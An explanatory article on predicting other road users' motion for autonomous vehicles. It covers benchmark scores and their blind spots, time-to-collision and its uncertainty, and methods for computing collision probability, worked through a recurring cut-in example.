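A decoder turns these numbers into possible futures, called modes. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates the modes in order, conditioning each on those before it, which makes later modes more likely to cover different manoeuvres. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) builds each future from four 1.5 s segments. After each segment, it looks up the lanes and neighbours around the new predicted position, which matters when a car turns into another street.

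The output can take several forms. The simplest is a handful of paths with a score for each, which gives no information about how far the car might stray from a path. A Gaussian mixture adds this. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty*, use a predictor called Motion Transformer, whose distribution for a road user at time step $k$ is

$$p_k = \sum_m \pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{k,m}, \Sigma_{k,m})$$

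with one bell curve per mode $m$, weighted by the mode's probability $\pi_m$. Other predictors divide the road into cells and give each cell a probability of being occupied. Such a grid can represent any shape, but separate grids for 2 s and 3 s do not show which earlier positions lead to which later ones. Language-model-style predictors choose from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, called motion tokens, and draw them one after another. Each run gives one complete path, so the software can draw hundreds of paths and count how many hit the ego vehicle.

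Gaussian mixtures usually treat the errors at different time steps as independent once the mode is fixed, although a car that is ahead of its predicted position after 1 s will probably still be ahead after 5 s. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) gives each mode a bounded drift that all its time steps share. On pedestrian data, observing eight steps of the true path reduced the predicted standard deviation by 23.6%, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary mixture of the same size. However, the ordinary mixture gave the recorded paths a higher likelihood.

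Planners can wait to see which mode occurs before committing to a response. Bouzidi and colleagues' planner computes one shared course of action for the first moments and then a separate branch for each selected mode, since the ego vehicle will probably have seen by then which manoeuvre is happening. In the cut-in case, the vehicle might slow slightly for a second and then either brake or pass.

### Scores on current benchmarks

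On Argoverse 2, a predictor sees 5 s of motion and submits six paths for the next 6 s. The main measures use the endpoints. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, is the distance from the true endpoint to the closest of the six, and a miss means that all six are more than 2 m away. *MoCAR* compares single models, without averaging over several networks:

| Model | Endpoint error, top-ranked path | Endpoint error, closest of six | Misses | Brier-minFDE |
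|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet (2023) | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% | 1.91 |
| DeMo (2024) | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.84 |
| DONUT (2025) | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% | 1.79 |
| MoCAR (2026) | 4.08 m | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.83 |

Brier-minFDE is the official ranking score, and lower is better. It adds $(1-p)^2$ to the endpoint error, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave the closest path. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) instead defines $p$ as the highest predicted probability, which would let a predictor avoid the penalty by always giving one path a probability of 1.

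Predictors tested on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset give six possible paths over 8 s. The main score, soft mAP, runs from 0 to 1. A path counts as correct if it ends inside a box around the true endpoint, and the score is higher when correct paths are given more confidence than wrong ones. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) reached 0.502 with DONUT-NLL, a version of DONUT that they trained to predict a full probability distribution. The best earlier result in their comparison, from a combination of several networks, was 0.480.

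### What the scores leave out

The distance scores hardly depend on mode probabilities. Suppose two predictors submit the same paths in the cut-in case, but one gives the cut-in a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.02. Their minFDE is identical, but the resulting collision probabilities differ by a factor of ten. Brier-minFDE penalises the error only slightly. If one car in five cuts in, the average penalty is 0.16 for the correct predictor and 0.19 for the overconfident one. The 0.03 difference is smaller than the gap between DONUT and MoCAR in the table.

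A score also depends on how the software picks its six paths. With the same trained network, Knoche and colleagues got a soft mAP of 0.502 and a minFDE of 1.33 m when they chose paths to cover many possible endpoints. When they chose paths to keep the distance error small, minFDE improved to 1.03 m but soft mAP dropped to 0.165. Neither metric describes the underlying distribution that a risk calculation needs.

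Winner-take-all training, the usual method, makes the probabilities assigned to predicted paths less reliable. It corrects only the predicted path, or mode, closest to the recorded one, which stops all modes from collapsing into one. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that this closely resembles k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides data into groups around their centres. The method tends to split one manoeuvre into several modes, each with a small and unstable probability.

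Splitting probability among similar modes can remove a whole manoeuvre from the prediction when a predictor produces 64 modes and keeps only the six most probable. If lane keeping has a probability of 0.8 split evenly over 40 modes, each gets 0.02, and a cut-in with ten modes of 0.02 each may be missing from the final six. Wu and colleagues reduce the problem without retraining, either by merging nearby paths and adding their probabilities or by recalculating the probabilities so that neighbouring modes share them.

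Zhou and colleagues write that the scores of different modes need not add up to one, because their ranking is enough for planning. Ranking may be enough for a planner that only picks the most likely path, but not for one that adds up risk over modes, because the cut-in ranks second whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.02. The limitations section of *MoCAR* is more careful and notes that its scores are tested only for ranking, not as calibrated probabilities.

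Average scores also barely reflect errors on rare manoeuvres. On the Argoverse 2 validation data, *MoCAR* had a miss rate of 28% for road users that turned by at least 45 degrees and 12% for the others. Its overall miss rate was 13% because most road users did not turn that sharply. A manoeuvre that happens once in a thousand scenes, such as a driver swerving across two lanes, can change the miss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Soft mAP is somewhat better because it averages over types of manoeuvre, but the types are broad, such as "straight" and "left".

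### Predicting several road users together

Most of these scores treat each road user separately, which loses information when their movements depend on each other. Suppose a second car, on the ego vehicle's other side, also has a 0.2 chance of cutting in. With these same separate predictions, the chance that at least one car cuts in is 0.36 if the drivers decide independently, 0.40 if each waits whenever the other goes, and 0.20 if they would cut in only together, to avoid the same obstacle.

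A joint predictor instead outputs complete scenes, with one path for every road user and one probability for each scene. This avoids combining modes afterwards, which quickly becomes unmanageable because ten road users with six modes each have about 60 million combinations. But six scenes cannot cover much of that variety. Zhou and colleagues' joint model led their comparison on Waymo's 2025 interaction benchmark and still missed 38% of the time, against 12% when they predicted each road user separately on the standard benchmark. Part of the difference arises because the joint benchmark selects road users that interact.

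Training involves a similar compromise. In the examples in *IMR* (2026), a loss on whole scenes left some real outcomes without a matching prediction, while a loss on individual modes gave varied but less accurate paths. Combining the two losses improved on the previous best model by 0.06 on Argoverse 2's multi-agent benchmark.

It is less clear whether joint prediction improves driving. In *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, Wang (2026) trained a predictor to generate scenes that each pair a path for the ego vehicle with paths for the surrounding traffic. Wang then recombined the learned pairs without changing any road user's own forecast. The standard accuracy scores did not change, but the planner chose a different action on 3.0% of routes, or 8.1% with a setting that tied the traffic more closely to the ego vehicle's plan. Neither the learned nor the recombined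 pairs gave clearly better outcomes against the recorded traffic.

### When others react to the ego vehicle

To allow for other drivers' reactions, a predictor can produce a separate forecast for each plan under consideration. Wang's planner does this by reweighting the joint scenes:

$$\tilde{p}_m \propto p_m\,e^{-d_m/\tau}$$

Here $d_m$ is the average distance between the candidate plan and the ego path in scene $m$, and a smaller $\tau$ gives close matches more relative weight.

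A forecast for the cut-in case might contain two scenes. In the first, with probability 0.8, the ego vehicle holds its speed and the other car stays in its own lane. In the second, with probability 0.2, the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed, and the other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The two ego paths are 11.9 m apart on average over 6 s. With $\tau$ at 4 m, a plan to hold speed lowers the cut-in probability from 0.2 to 0.012, and a plan to brake raises it to 0.83. According to this forecast, the ego vehicle can keep the other car out of its lane by holding its speed.

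Many drivers will wait for a faster car to pass. A planner that ignores this overestimates the danger of assertive plans and may never find a gap at a busy merge.

A predictor learns what usually happens alongside an action, which can differ from what the action causes. Suppose 80% of drivers would yield to a merging car. Human drivers often recognize the other 20% and wait, so recordings of completed merges might show the other driver yielding 99% of the time. An ego vehicle that merges without recognizing these drivers will encounter the full 20%. If a collision follows whenever the other driver does not yield, the collision probability is 0.2, but the predictor estimates 0.01. Ordinary driving data contain few crashes that could correct this error, and a planner that searches many plans for the lowest predicted risk will tend to select plans whose risk the predictor underestimates.

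Wang's test cannot settle this question because recorded traffic does not react when the ego vehicle does something new. As a precaution, if any candidate on a route is too far from every ego path in the joint forecast, the planner switches the whole route to forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's plan.

A stricter precaution would be to use plan-dependent forecasts only to choose among plans that remain safe if the other driver does not yield. In the cut-in case, an ego vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 13.3 m to lose its 10 m/s of closing speed, so it can hold its speed for about 1.7 s before it depends on the other driver yielding. This rule would slow merging in dense traffic, but it seems hard to improve on until someone measures how real drivers respond to assertive autonomous vehicles.

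### How much each part of prediction matters

Xu and colleagues removed parts of a complete system and counted the collisions, whereas benchmarks score prediction on its own. In their system, a multiple model filter estimates the probability of each manoeuvre, and a forecaster then moves a simple steering model along the lane for each one. Because the model steers back towards its lane, its covariance stays bounded. The software adds the ego vehicle's position error and computes a collision probability. If this exceeds 0.01, the ego vehicle must keep to the part of its lane that the other car's predicted outline does not cross.

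In 100 simulated trials at a four-way junction without traffic lights, the full pipeline had no collisions. A planner that assumed constant velocity and ignored uncertainty collided in 36. The full pipeline's successful crossings took longer, averaging 11.9 s compared with 7.7 s for the simpler planner.

The collision rate rose to 29% without intent estimation, 9% without the forecaster and 5% without localization uncertainty. The 29% probably overstates the value of estimating intent, because the estimate was replaced with a randomly chosen manoeuvre, which the software treated as certain even though it was wrong two times out of three. Giving each manoeuvre an equal probability would have been a fairer comparison.

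A constant-velocity model replaced the forecaster. Seven of its nine collisions happened when the other car drove straight on, where a straight-line prediction should work best. Xu and colleagues blame the model's growing covariance, which caused errors in the estimated timing of a possible collision.

The 5% collision rate is harder to interpret. In that version, the software received near-perfect position measurements, and Xu and colleagues attribute the collisions to underestimated uncertainty. But if the measurements were that good, a small covariance was correct, and the wider margins in the full pipeline may have been compensating for some other error. Five collisions against none is also weak evidence with only 100 trials each. Even zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

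The main trials and the removal tests involved only two vehicles, simulated Gaussian noise and manoeuvres on the filter's list. The full pipeline also avoided collisions in simulations with three other vehicles in a queue and at a three-way junction, and in a few runs with small robots. In one robot run, the other robot zigzagged in a way that matched no manoeuvre on the list. The manoeuvre probabilities kept switching, but the ego robot stayed cautious and crossed safely. This single slow run is weak evidence of how the pipeline would handle unfamiliar behaviour at 20 m/s.

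The planner acts only on the most likely manoeuvre, which is a more serious limitation in the cut-in case. Xu and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can understate the danger of an unlikely manoeuvre with a high collision probability, but their own rule can leave that manoeuvre out altogether. If lane keeping has a probability of 0.8, the planner would check only that manoeuvre, find almost no risk, and treat the whole lane as safe, despite a one-in-five chance that the other car moves into it.

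## Computing time-to-collision and its spread

If the other car does cut in, the ego vehicle needs to know how much time it has left. For a gap $s$ and a closing speed $v$, the time-to-collision (TTC) is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{v}$$

which gives the 3.0 s found in the first section.

But a driver who has just changed lanes may have to brake for traffic ahead. If the closing speed grows at a rate $a$, contact comes when $vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 = s$, so

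$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\sqrt{v^2 + 2as} - v}{a}$$

If the other car brakes at 3 m/s², TTC falls to 2.2 s, and the cars meet at 16.7 m/s instead of 10 m/s. Traffic researchers call a TTC that accounts for acceleration "modified TTC". In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) consider constant acceleration a reasonable assumption for articulated lorries, whose weight keeps their acceleration from changing quickly. The assumption is less safe for cars, because the noisy acceleration estimates that degraded the long predictions in the previous section also affect modified TTC. An error of 1 m/s² changes the 3.0 s TTC to 2.6 s or 3.7 s, depending on its sign.

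### How hard the vehicle must brake

TTC does not show whether the brakes can still prevent the collision. For that, engineers compute the required deceleration, which is the constant braking that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2s} = \frac{v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

In the cut-in case, avoiding a collision takes a deceleration of 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking. A car 60 m ahead that the ego vehicle approaches at 20 m/s also has a TTC of 3.0 s, but avoiding it takes 3.3 m/s².

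*A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020), a simulation study of road-hazard warnings, counts a conflict when TTC drops below 1.5 s or the required deceleration exceeds 3.35 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the two limits are almost equivalent. At 20 m/s, a TTC of 1.5 s requires a deceleration of 6.7 m/s², so a fixed TTC limit leaves less braking margin at higher closing speeds, where an impact would be more severe.

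The simple formula omits reaction time and any braking by the other car. A half-second delay uses up 5 m of the gap and raises the required deceleration to 2.0 m/s². If the other car brakes to a stop at 3 m/s², it travels another 16.7 m. The ego vehicle must then stop from 20 m/s within 46.7 m, which requires a deceleration of 4.3 m/s².

Steering may be easier than braking, so *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) measures risk by the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that avoids contact. If the other car is directly ahead, the ego vehicle must move 2.0 m sideways in 3.0 s, which takes 0.44 m/s². That is about a quarter of the braking figure, but steering helps only if the next lane is free.

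### From errors in the track to errors in TTC

The gap and the closing speed both come from a track, so both contain errors. When the errors are small compared with the closing speed and the gap, the variance of TTC is approximately

$$\sigma_{\text{TTC}}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_s^2}{v^2} + \frac{s^2\sigma_v^2}{v^4} - \frac{2s\,\sigma_{sv}}{v^3}$$

where $\sigma_{sv}$ is the covariance of the gap and closing-speed errors. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 m and 1 m/s, with no covariance. The gap error alone would give TTC a standard deviation of 0.05 s, and the speed error alone 0.30 s. Together they also give 0.30 s, so a more accurate distance sensor would barely help.

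These figures cover only measurement errors. If the other car also has an unknown acceleration with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², that alone gives a spread of 0.45 s, and the total rises to 0.54 s.

The spread is also lopsided because TTC is calculated by dividing by an uncertain speed. If the true closing speed is 2 m/s lower than estimated, TTC is 3.75 s, and if it is 2 m/s higher, TTC is 2.5 s. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) finds that, for aircraft, the time to closest approach stays Gaussian when only the positions are uncertain.

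The approximation fails when the cars are closing slowly. With the same 30 m gap and the same errors, but an estimated closing speed of 1 m/s, there is a 16% chance that the true closing speed is zero or negative, meaning the cars are not closing. The formulas give a TTC of 30 s with a standard deviation of 30 s, which puts a good part of the bell curve at negative times.

The mean TTC is infinite even after discarding the cases where the cars are not closing. A closing speed of 0.01 m/s gives a TTC of 3,000 s, and 0.001 m/s gives 30,000 s, so TTC grows as fast as these low speeds become rare. In a simulation, the average would keep jumping whenever a sampled closing speed fell close to zero. This is true of any bell curve over closing speed, but in the cut-in case zero is ten standard deviations from the mean closing speed, so no practical simulation would reach it.

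The probability that TTC is below a chosen limit $L$ does not have this problem. As long as the gap is positive, TTC is below $L$ exactly when $s < vL$, so the software never has to divide by the closing speed. If the errors are Gaussian,

$$P(\text{TTC} < L) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{vL - s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + L^2\sigma_v^2 - 2L\,\sigma_{sv}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $x$. Cars that are not closing simply count as being above the limit.

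| Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Probability that TTC is below 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 3 s | 2.5% |
| 30 m | 1 m/s | 30 s | practically 0 |
| 6 m | 1 m/s | 6 s | 8% |

The car 6 m ahead has twice the TTC of the car in the cut-in case, but it is about three times as likely to be within 2.5 s of contact. A system that compared only TTC values would wrongly rank the cut-in car as the greater risk.

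The 2.5% in the first row applies if the other car has moved into the lane. Before a cut-in, the software has to multiply it by the 0.2 probability that the car will cut in, which gives 0.5%. Neither figure is a collision probability, because both assume that the two cars hold their speeds.

Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022) object in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions* that most such measures come without any statement of uncertainty. Altendorfer and Wilkmann instead treat TTC as a distribution of collision times, which they identify with the collision probability rate. When they simulated a car approaching from straight ahead, this distribution peaked before the single-value TTC, so a single value can make a collision look later than its most likely time. The difference grew as the car's motion became less predictable.

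### Where the basic formula fails

The one-lane formula gives either no TTC or the wrong one for a car still in the next lane. If the software considers only cars in the ego vehicle's lane, the car in the cut-in case has no TTC. If it ignores the sideways gap, every car the ego vehicle overtakes seems to be on a collision course.

Two-dimensional TTC addresses this by projecting the rectangular outlines of both vehicles forward at constant velocity and finding when they first overlap. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes one way to compute it. The software draws a line from each corner of one vehicle in the direction of the relative velocity and finds where it meets the other vehicle's outline. The shortest distance from a corner to its meeting point, divided by the relative speed, is the TTC. The vehicles don't need to share a lane, so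 the method also works for crossing paths.

In the cut-in case, TTC depends on how fast the other car drifts sideways. At 0.6 m/s, it closes the 1.5 m lateral gap in 2.5 s, so the ego vehicle hits its rear after 3.0 s. At 0.4 m/s, the sides of the cars touch after 3.75 s. At 0.3 m/s, the other car needs 5.0 s to close the gap, by which time the ego vehicle has passed, so TTC is infinite.

A small difference in speed therefore changes the TTC a lot. After one second of measurements, the tracker described earlier estimated the sideways speed only to within 0.27 m/s. If the true speed is 0.5 m/s, about a third of estimates with that error fall below 0.385 m/s and give an infinite TTC, even though a collision is coming.

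Turning vehicles are a further problem because their velocity changes. An earlier two-dimensional formula also assumed that both vehicles point the same way. Behera and colleagues correct for different headings and treat a lorry's tractor and trailer as separate rectangles. In 30 simulated cut-ins by lorries, their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 of 15 for the earlier formula.

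Every version of TTC that assumes constant speed is infinite when one car follows another at the same speed, so close following looks safe. If both cars drive at 20 m/s with 5 m between them and the front car brakes at 6 m/s², they collide within 1.3 s unless the car behind reacts. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, shows the danger because it is only 0.25 s before the braking starts. Software can also compute TTC on the assumption that the car in front is about to brake.

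Noise also makes TTC unstable at such low closing speeds. As the estimated closing speed varies from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s to slightly below zero, the TTC of a car 30 m ahead jumps from 15 s to 60 s to infinity. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, computes TTC only when the closing speed exceeds 0.5 feet per second (0.15 m/s). This avoids dividing by a number near zero, but it leaves the close follower without a value. The inverse, $v/s$, is more stable because it passes smoothly through zero when the cars stop closing. Waiting for several low TTC values in a row also filters out jumps, but a one-second wait would take a third of the time available in the cut-in case.

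### Near-misses and image expansion

Two-dimensional TTC is also infinite for any near-miss, however narrow, because the road users' outlines never touch. Suppose a cyclist crosses the ego vehicle's lane and clears it after 2.5 s, and the ego vehicle reaches the same spot after 3.0 s. Post-encroachment time (PET), the time between the first road user leaving the shared area and the second entering it, is 0.5 s here. It shows how small a delay to the cyclist would have caused a crash.

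PET is useful for studying dangerous junctions but comes too late to prevent a collision. *HERMES* (2026) points out that it can't be calculated until the first road user has cleared the area. A predicted version, called time advantage, uses expected arrival times, so it again assumes unchanged motion. The same PET can also indicate different levels of danger for different road users. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) notes that a PET of 2 s may be dangerous for cars at a junction but is common among cyclists.

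A camera can estimate TTC without knowing the distance. An object's width in the image, $w$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so if it approaches at constant speed,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{w}{\dot{w}}$$

where $\dot{w}$ is the rate at which the width grows. The object's true size and distance cancel out. This avoids the error from a tilted camera described earlier, which could shift a distance estimate by 0.6 m.

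With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 2.0 m wide and 30 m away is 66.7 pixels wide in the image. After 0.1 s in the cut-in case, it is 69.0 pixels wide. The software correctly calculates a time-to-collision of 2.9 s from this growth of 2.3 pixels, but an error of one pixel in the growth would change the result to 2.0 s or 5.1 s. If the images are half a second apart, the same error gives a result between 2.3 s and 2.7 s, around a true value of 2.5 s.

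Image expansion has other sources of error. A car that starts to turn shows more of its side, so its image widens even if it comes no closer. The method also estimates the time until the object reaches the camera, so if the camera is 2 m behind the front bumper and the closing speed is 10 m/s, contact comes 0.2 s earlier than estimated. A car in the next lane also grows in the image as the ego vehicle catches up, so the software still has to check whether the two vehicles' paths meet.

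### Comparisons with real crashes and near-crashes

Plain TTC works very well in car-following. Jiao and colleagues tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded American drivers in the early 2000s. They treated the first 3 s of each event as safe and the last 3 s before the closest approach as dangerous. With a threshold of 4.2 s, TTC gave a warning in 94% of the dangerous periods and none of the safe ones. Required deceleration detected 92% of the dangerous periods, with false alarms in 8% of the safe ones. The ratio of the gap to the follower's stopping distance detected only 58%, with false alarms in 26%.

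These results overstate how well all the measures perform because the researchers chose each limit using the same 66 events. The safe periods add up to just over three minutes of driving, far too little to establish a false-alarm rate. All but two of the events involved a car directly ahead or behind.

One of the near-crashes that TTC missed was a real cut-in. A car merged in front of the recorded vehicle, whose driver braked to avoid a collision. TTC never fell below 10.59 s, but required deceleration did give a warning.

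*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared two-dimensional measures on the 100-Car events and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct when the warning threshold was set to catch at least 90% of dangerous events. Warning time is how far ahead the measure warned, averaged over the events it caught, when the threshold was set so that at least 90% of warnings were correct.

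| Measure | 100-Car precision | 100-Car warning time | SHRP2 precision | SHRP2 warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65% | 3.3 s | 0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 98% | 2.9 s | 76% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency Index | 97% | 3.5 s | 70% | 2.1 s |

The Emergency Index measures how strongly a vehicle must brake or otherwise act to avoid the other vehicle's path. Measures learned from driving data did better than all three on the SHRP2 crashes.

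The 65% precision for two-dimensional TTC is only 7 percentage points better than that of a system that warned every time, which would have been right 58% of the time because the 100-Car data contained 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones. When the measure had to catch only 80% of dangerous events, its precision was 99%. The difference is probably because some dangerous events never produced a finite TTC, so catching them required warning about almost everything.

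The same problem could explain the 0% precision on SHRP2, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. If too many crashes had an infinite TTC, no limit would catch 90% of them, and the precision would default to zero.

Poor tracks may partly explain these results. The SHRP2 data omit vehicle positions to protect drivers' privacy, so Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the paths from recorded speeds, turning rates and forward radar, as they describe in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. Radar's weak sideways accuracy would hurt two-dimensional TTC in particular. An autonomous vehicle that also has cameras and lidar might get better results from the same formula, but neither comparison tested such a vehicle.

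## Computing the probability of overlap at one instant

The 3.0 s TTC in the cut-in case applies only if the other car moves over and both cars hold their speeds. To get a collision probability, software can first compute how likely the two cars' outlines are to overlap at one chosen instant. Combining the probabilities for many instants is a separate problem, because cars that overlap at 3.4 s will usually still overlap at 3.5 s.

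Three numbers describe where the other car is relative to the ego vehicle: how far ahead its centre is ($x$), how far to the side ($y$), and how much its heading differs ($\theta$). Tracking and prediction supply a probability density $p$ over these numbers. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* defines the overlap probability as

$$P = \int_{A} p(x, y, \theta)\,dx\,dy\,d\theta$$

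where $A$ is the set of all placements in which the two outlines intersect.

The integral is hard to solve because $A$ has an awkward shape that changes with the heading. Cossette, Clawson and Feit (2025) write in *Fast and Accurate Collision Probability Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles* that they know of no exact formula for two arbitrary polygons with Gaussian errors in position and heading. Practical methods therefore simplify the outlines or the errors, or estimate the integral by sampling.

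### The cut-in case with both cars parallel

If both cars point the same way, their outlines overlap when their centres are less than 4.5 m apart along the road and less than 2.0 m apart across it. The software can therefore treat the other car as a point and the ego vehicle as a rectangle 9.0 m long and 4.0 m wide. This enlarged rectangle is called a Minkowski sum, and *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) uses it to reduce the overlap probability to a single integral over a fixed region.

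With independent Gaussian errors along and across the road, that integral has an exact solution:

$$P = \left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{4.5-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-4.5-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right)\right]\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.0-\mu_y}{\sigma_y}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-2.0-\mu_y}{\sigma_y}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the expected distances between the centres, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations. If the errors in the two cars' positions are independent, their variances add, as *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) assumes. For example, if the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.4 m for the other car's predicted position and 0.3 m for how closely the ego vehicle follows its own plan, the relative sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

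Suppose the cars are exactly level, so the first bracket is 1. If the other car keeps its lane, its centre is expected to be 3.5 m to the side. It would have to be 1.5 m (three standard deviations) closer than that to touch the ego vehicle, which has a probability of 0.0013. If it has moved fully into the ego vehicle's lane, the probability of overlap is above 0.9999.

The overlap probability is the average over the two manoeuvres, weighted by the probability $\pi_m$ of each:

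$$P = \sum_m \pi_m P_m = 0.8 \times 0.0013 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.20$$

This weighting also makes Gaussian methods usable when the overall prediction is not Gaussian, which is why *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* recommends it.

The software doesn't know exactly when the cars will be level, though. At 3.4 s the other car's centre should be 0.5 m ahead of the ego vehicle's. With a gap error of 0.5 m and a closing-speed error of 1 m/s, the standard deviation along the road is

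$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + (3.4 \times 1)^2} = 3.4 \text{ m}$$

The first bracket falls to 0.80 and the overlap probability to 0.16. There is a 12% chance that the ego vehicle hasn't reached the other car by that instant and a 7% chance that it is already past. The cut-in is no less dangerous despite the lower figure, because the uncertain timing has only moved some of the probability to earlier and later instants.

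### Why every manoeuvre has to count

If the software used only the most likely manoeuvre, it would compute an overlap probability of 0.0013 instead of 0.20, about 150 times too low. Merging both manoeuvres into one bell curve, with a mean of 2.8 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m, gives 0.29, which is too high. Much of that probability comes from positions between the lanes.

Xu and colleagues act on the most likely manoeuvre because they distrust weighted sums. The weighted sum here, 0.20, is the correct probability given the information available to the software, though it is much lower than the near-certain overlap if the car cuts in. It is also 20 times their threshold of 0.01, so a planner that used the weighted sum with that threshold would react to the cut-in.

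They also argue that their filter compensates for uncertainty about the manoeuvre, because that uncertainty increases the covariance and so raises the computed collision probability. But the extra covariance comes from differences between the two filters' estimates of the other car's current state, and those estimates hardly differ before the car starts to drift. If they later differ by 0.5 m/s in sideways speed, the mixture adds only 0.2 m/s to the standard deviation. Even a higher probability would not help much here, because the planner blocks only the part of the lane that the other car crosses in its most likely forecast, and it blocks nothing if that forecast keeps the car in its own lane.

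A cautious planner could instead compute $P_m$ separately for every manoeuvre whose probability exceeds a small threshold, and check that the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision in each case. This would answer their objection and still account for the cut-in.

### Different headings

When the cars point in different directions, the enlarged rectangle becomes an eight-sided shape, which Philipp and Goehring call the collision octagon in *Analytic Collision Risk Calculation for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. The other car's centre traces this shape when that car slides around the ego vehicle's outline. In the cut-in case, a car that stays in its lane but is angled 5 degrees to it reaches 0.19 m further sideways, which raises the overlap probability from 0.0013 to 0.0045. An uncertain heading with a standard deviation of 5 degrees has about the same effect.

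Philipp and Goehring treat the heading as known, because a car's direction of motion largely determines it. They can then solve one of the two remaining integrals exactly and the other numerically. Computing the probability of overlap at 100 instants took 0.9 ms, compared with 95.6 ms for random sampling with 10,000 samples.

Their assumption causes little error on a straight road. A car that drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s while driving at 10 m/s points only 3 degrees away from the lane, and the software can include that angle in the octagon. The assumption is worse for a car pulling out of a parking space or one that the sensors have only just detected.

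Some shortcuts simplify the shape further. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on planning a robot's path among pedestrians, uses a square collision region so that the integral has an exact solution. The paper describes the square as a deliberate overestimate. That is correct if the two lengths that make up its side are full widths, but the paper calls them radii. If they are radii, the square is too small and would miss some collisions.

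*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) replaces the other car with five points, its four corners and its centre. It computes the probability that each point lies inside the ego vehicle's outline, then combines the five probabilities as if they were independent, although the points all move with the same car. If the two rear corners each have a 0.5 probability of being inside and are always inside together, the probability that at least one is inside is 0.5, but the independent formula gives 0.75.

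The five points can also miss a collision. Suppose a car crosses at right angles and its centre is 1.2 m to the side of the ego vehicle's centreline. Its front end then sticks out 5 cm beyond the ego vehicle's far side. The two cars overlap across the ego vehicle's whole width, yet all four corners and the centre are outside its outline, so the formula gives zero when the positions are known exactly.

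### Random sampling

Monte Carlo sampling avoids these problems with shape. The software draws a manoeuvre, a position and a heading at random from the prediction, checks whether the two outlines overlap, and repeats. The estimated probability is the share of draws in which they overlap. This method works for any outline and any distribution, including those from motion-token predictors that can only produce sample paths.

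Its weakness is small probabilities. With $N$ samples, the standard error relative to the true value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{N P}}$$

For the overlap probability of 0.20 in the cut-in case, 400 samples reduce the relative standard error to 10%. A probability of 0.001 needs about 100,000 samples to reach the same error. With only 1,000, the software would find one overlap on average, and 37% of the time it would find none and report a probability of zero.

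Philipp and Goehring's tests are consistent with this arithmetic. In a simulated approach whose collision rate peaked at about 0.01 per second, results from 1,000 and 10,000 runs differed visibly from a million-run reference, while results from 100,000 runs were close to it.

Sampling noise can also disrupt a planner. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* describes a simulation in which the ego vehicle overtook a slower car, with a limit on the collision probability at each step. With 1,000 random samples per estimate, eight runs of the same situation produced eight different paths. In four of the runs, the planner reached a point where it could find no permitted plan. Plans close to the limit met it with one set of samples and exceeded it with the next.

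Reusing the same random draws would make the runs repeatable, but the estimate would still jump whenever a small change in the plan moved a sample into or out of overlap.

Cossette and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Zoox, divide the error distribution into a grid of up to 16 by 16 cells, place one sample in each cell, and weight each sample by its cell's probability. They use fewer cells when the position error is small, because the samples would otherwise be nearly identical. Their method covers a whole trajectory at once and took a median of 0.21 ms on recordings from Zoox vehicles.

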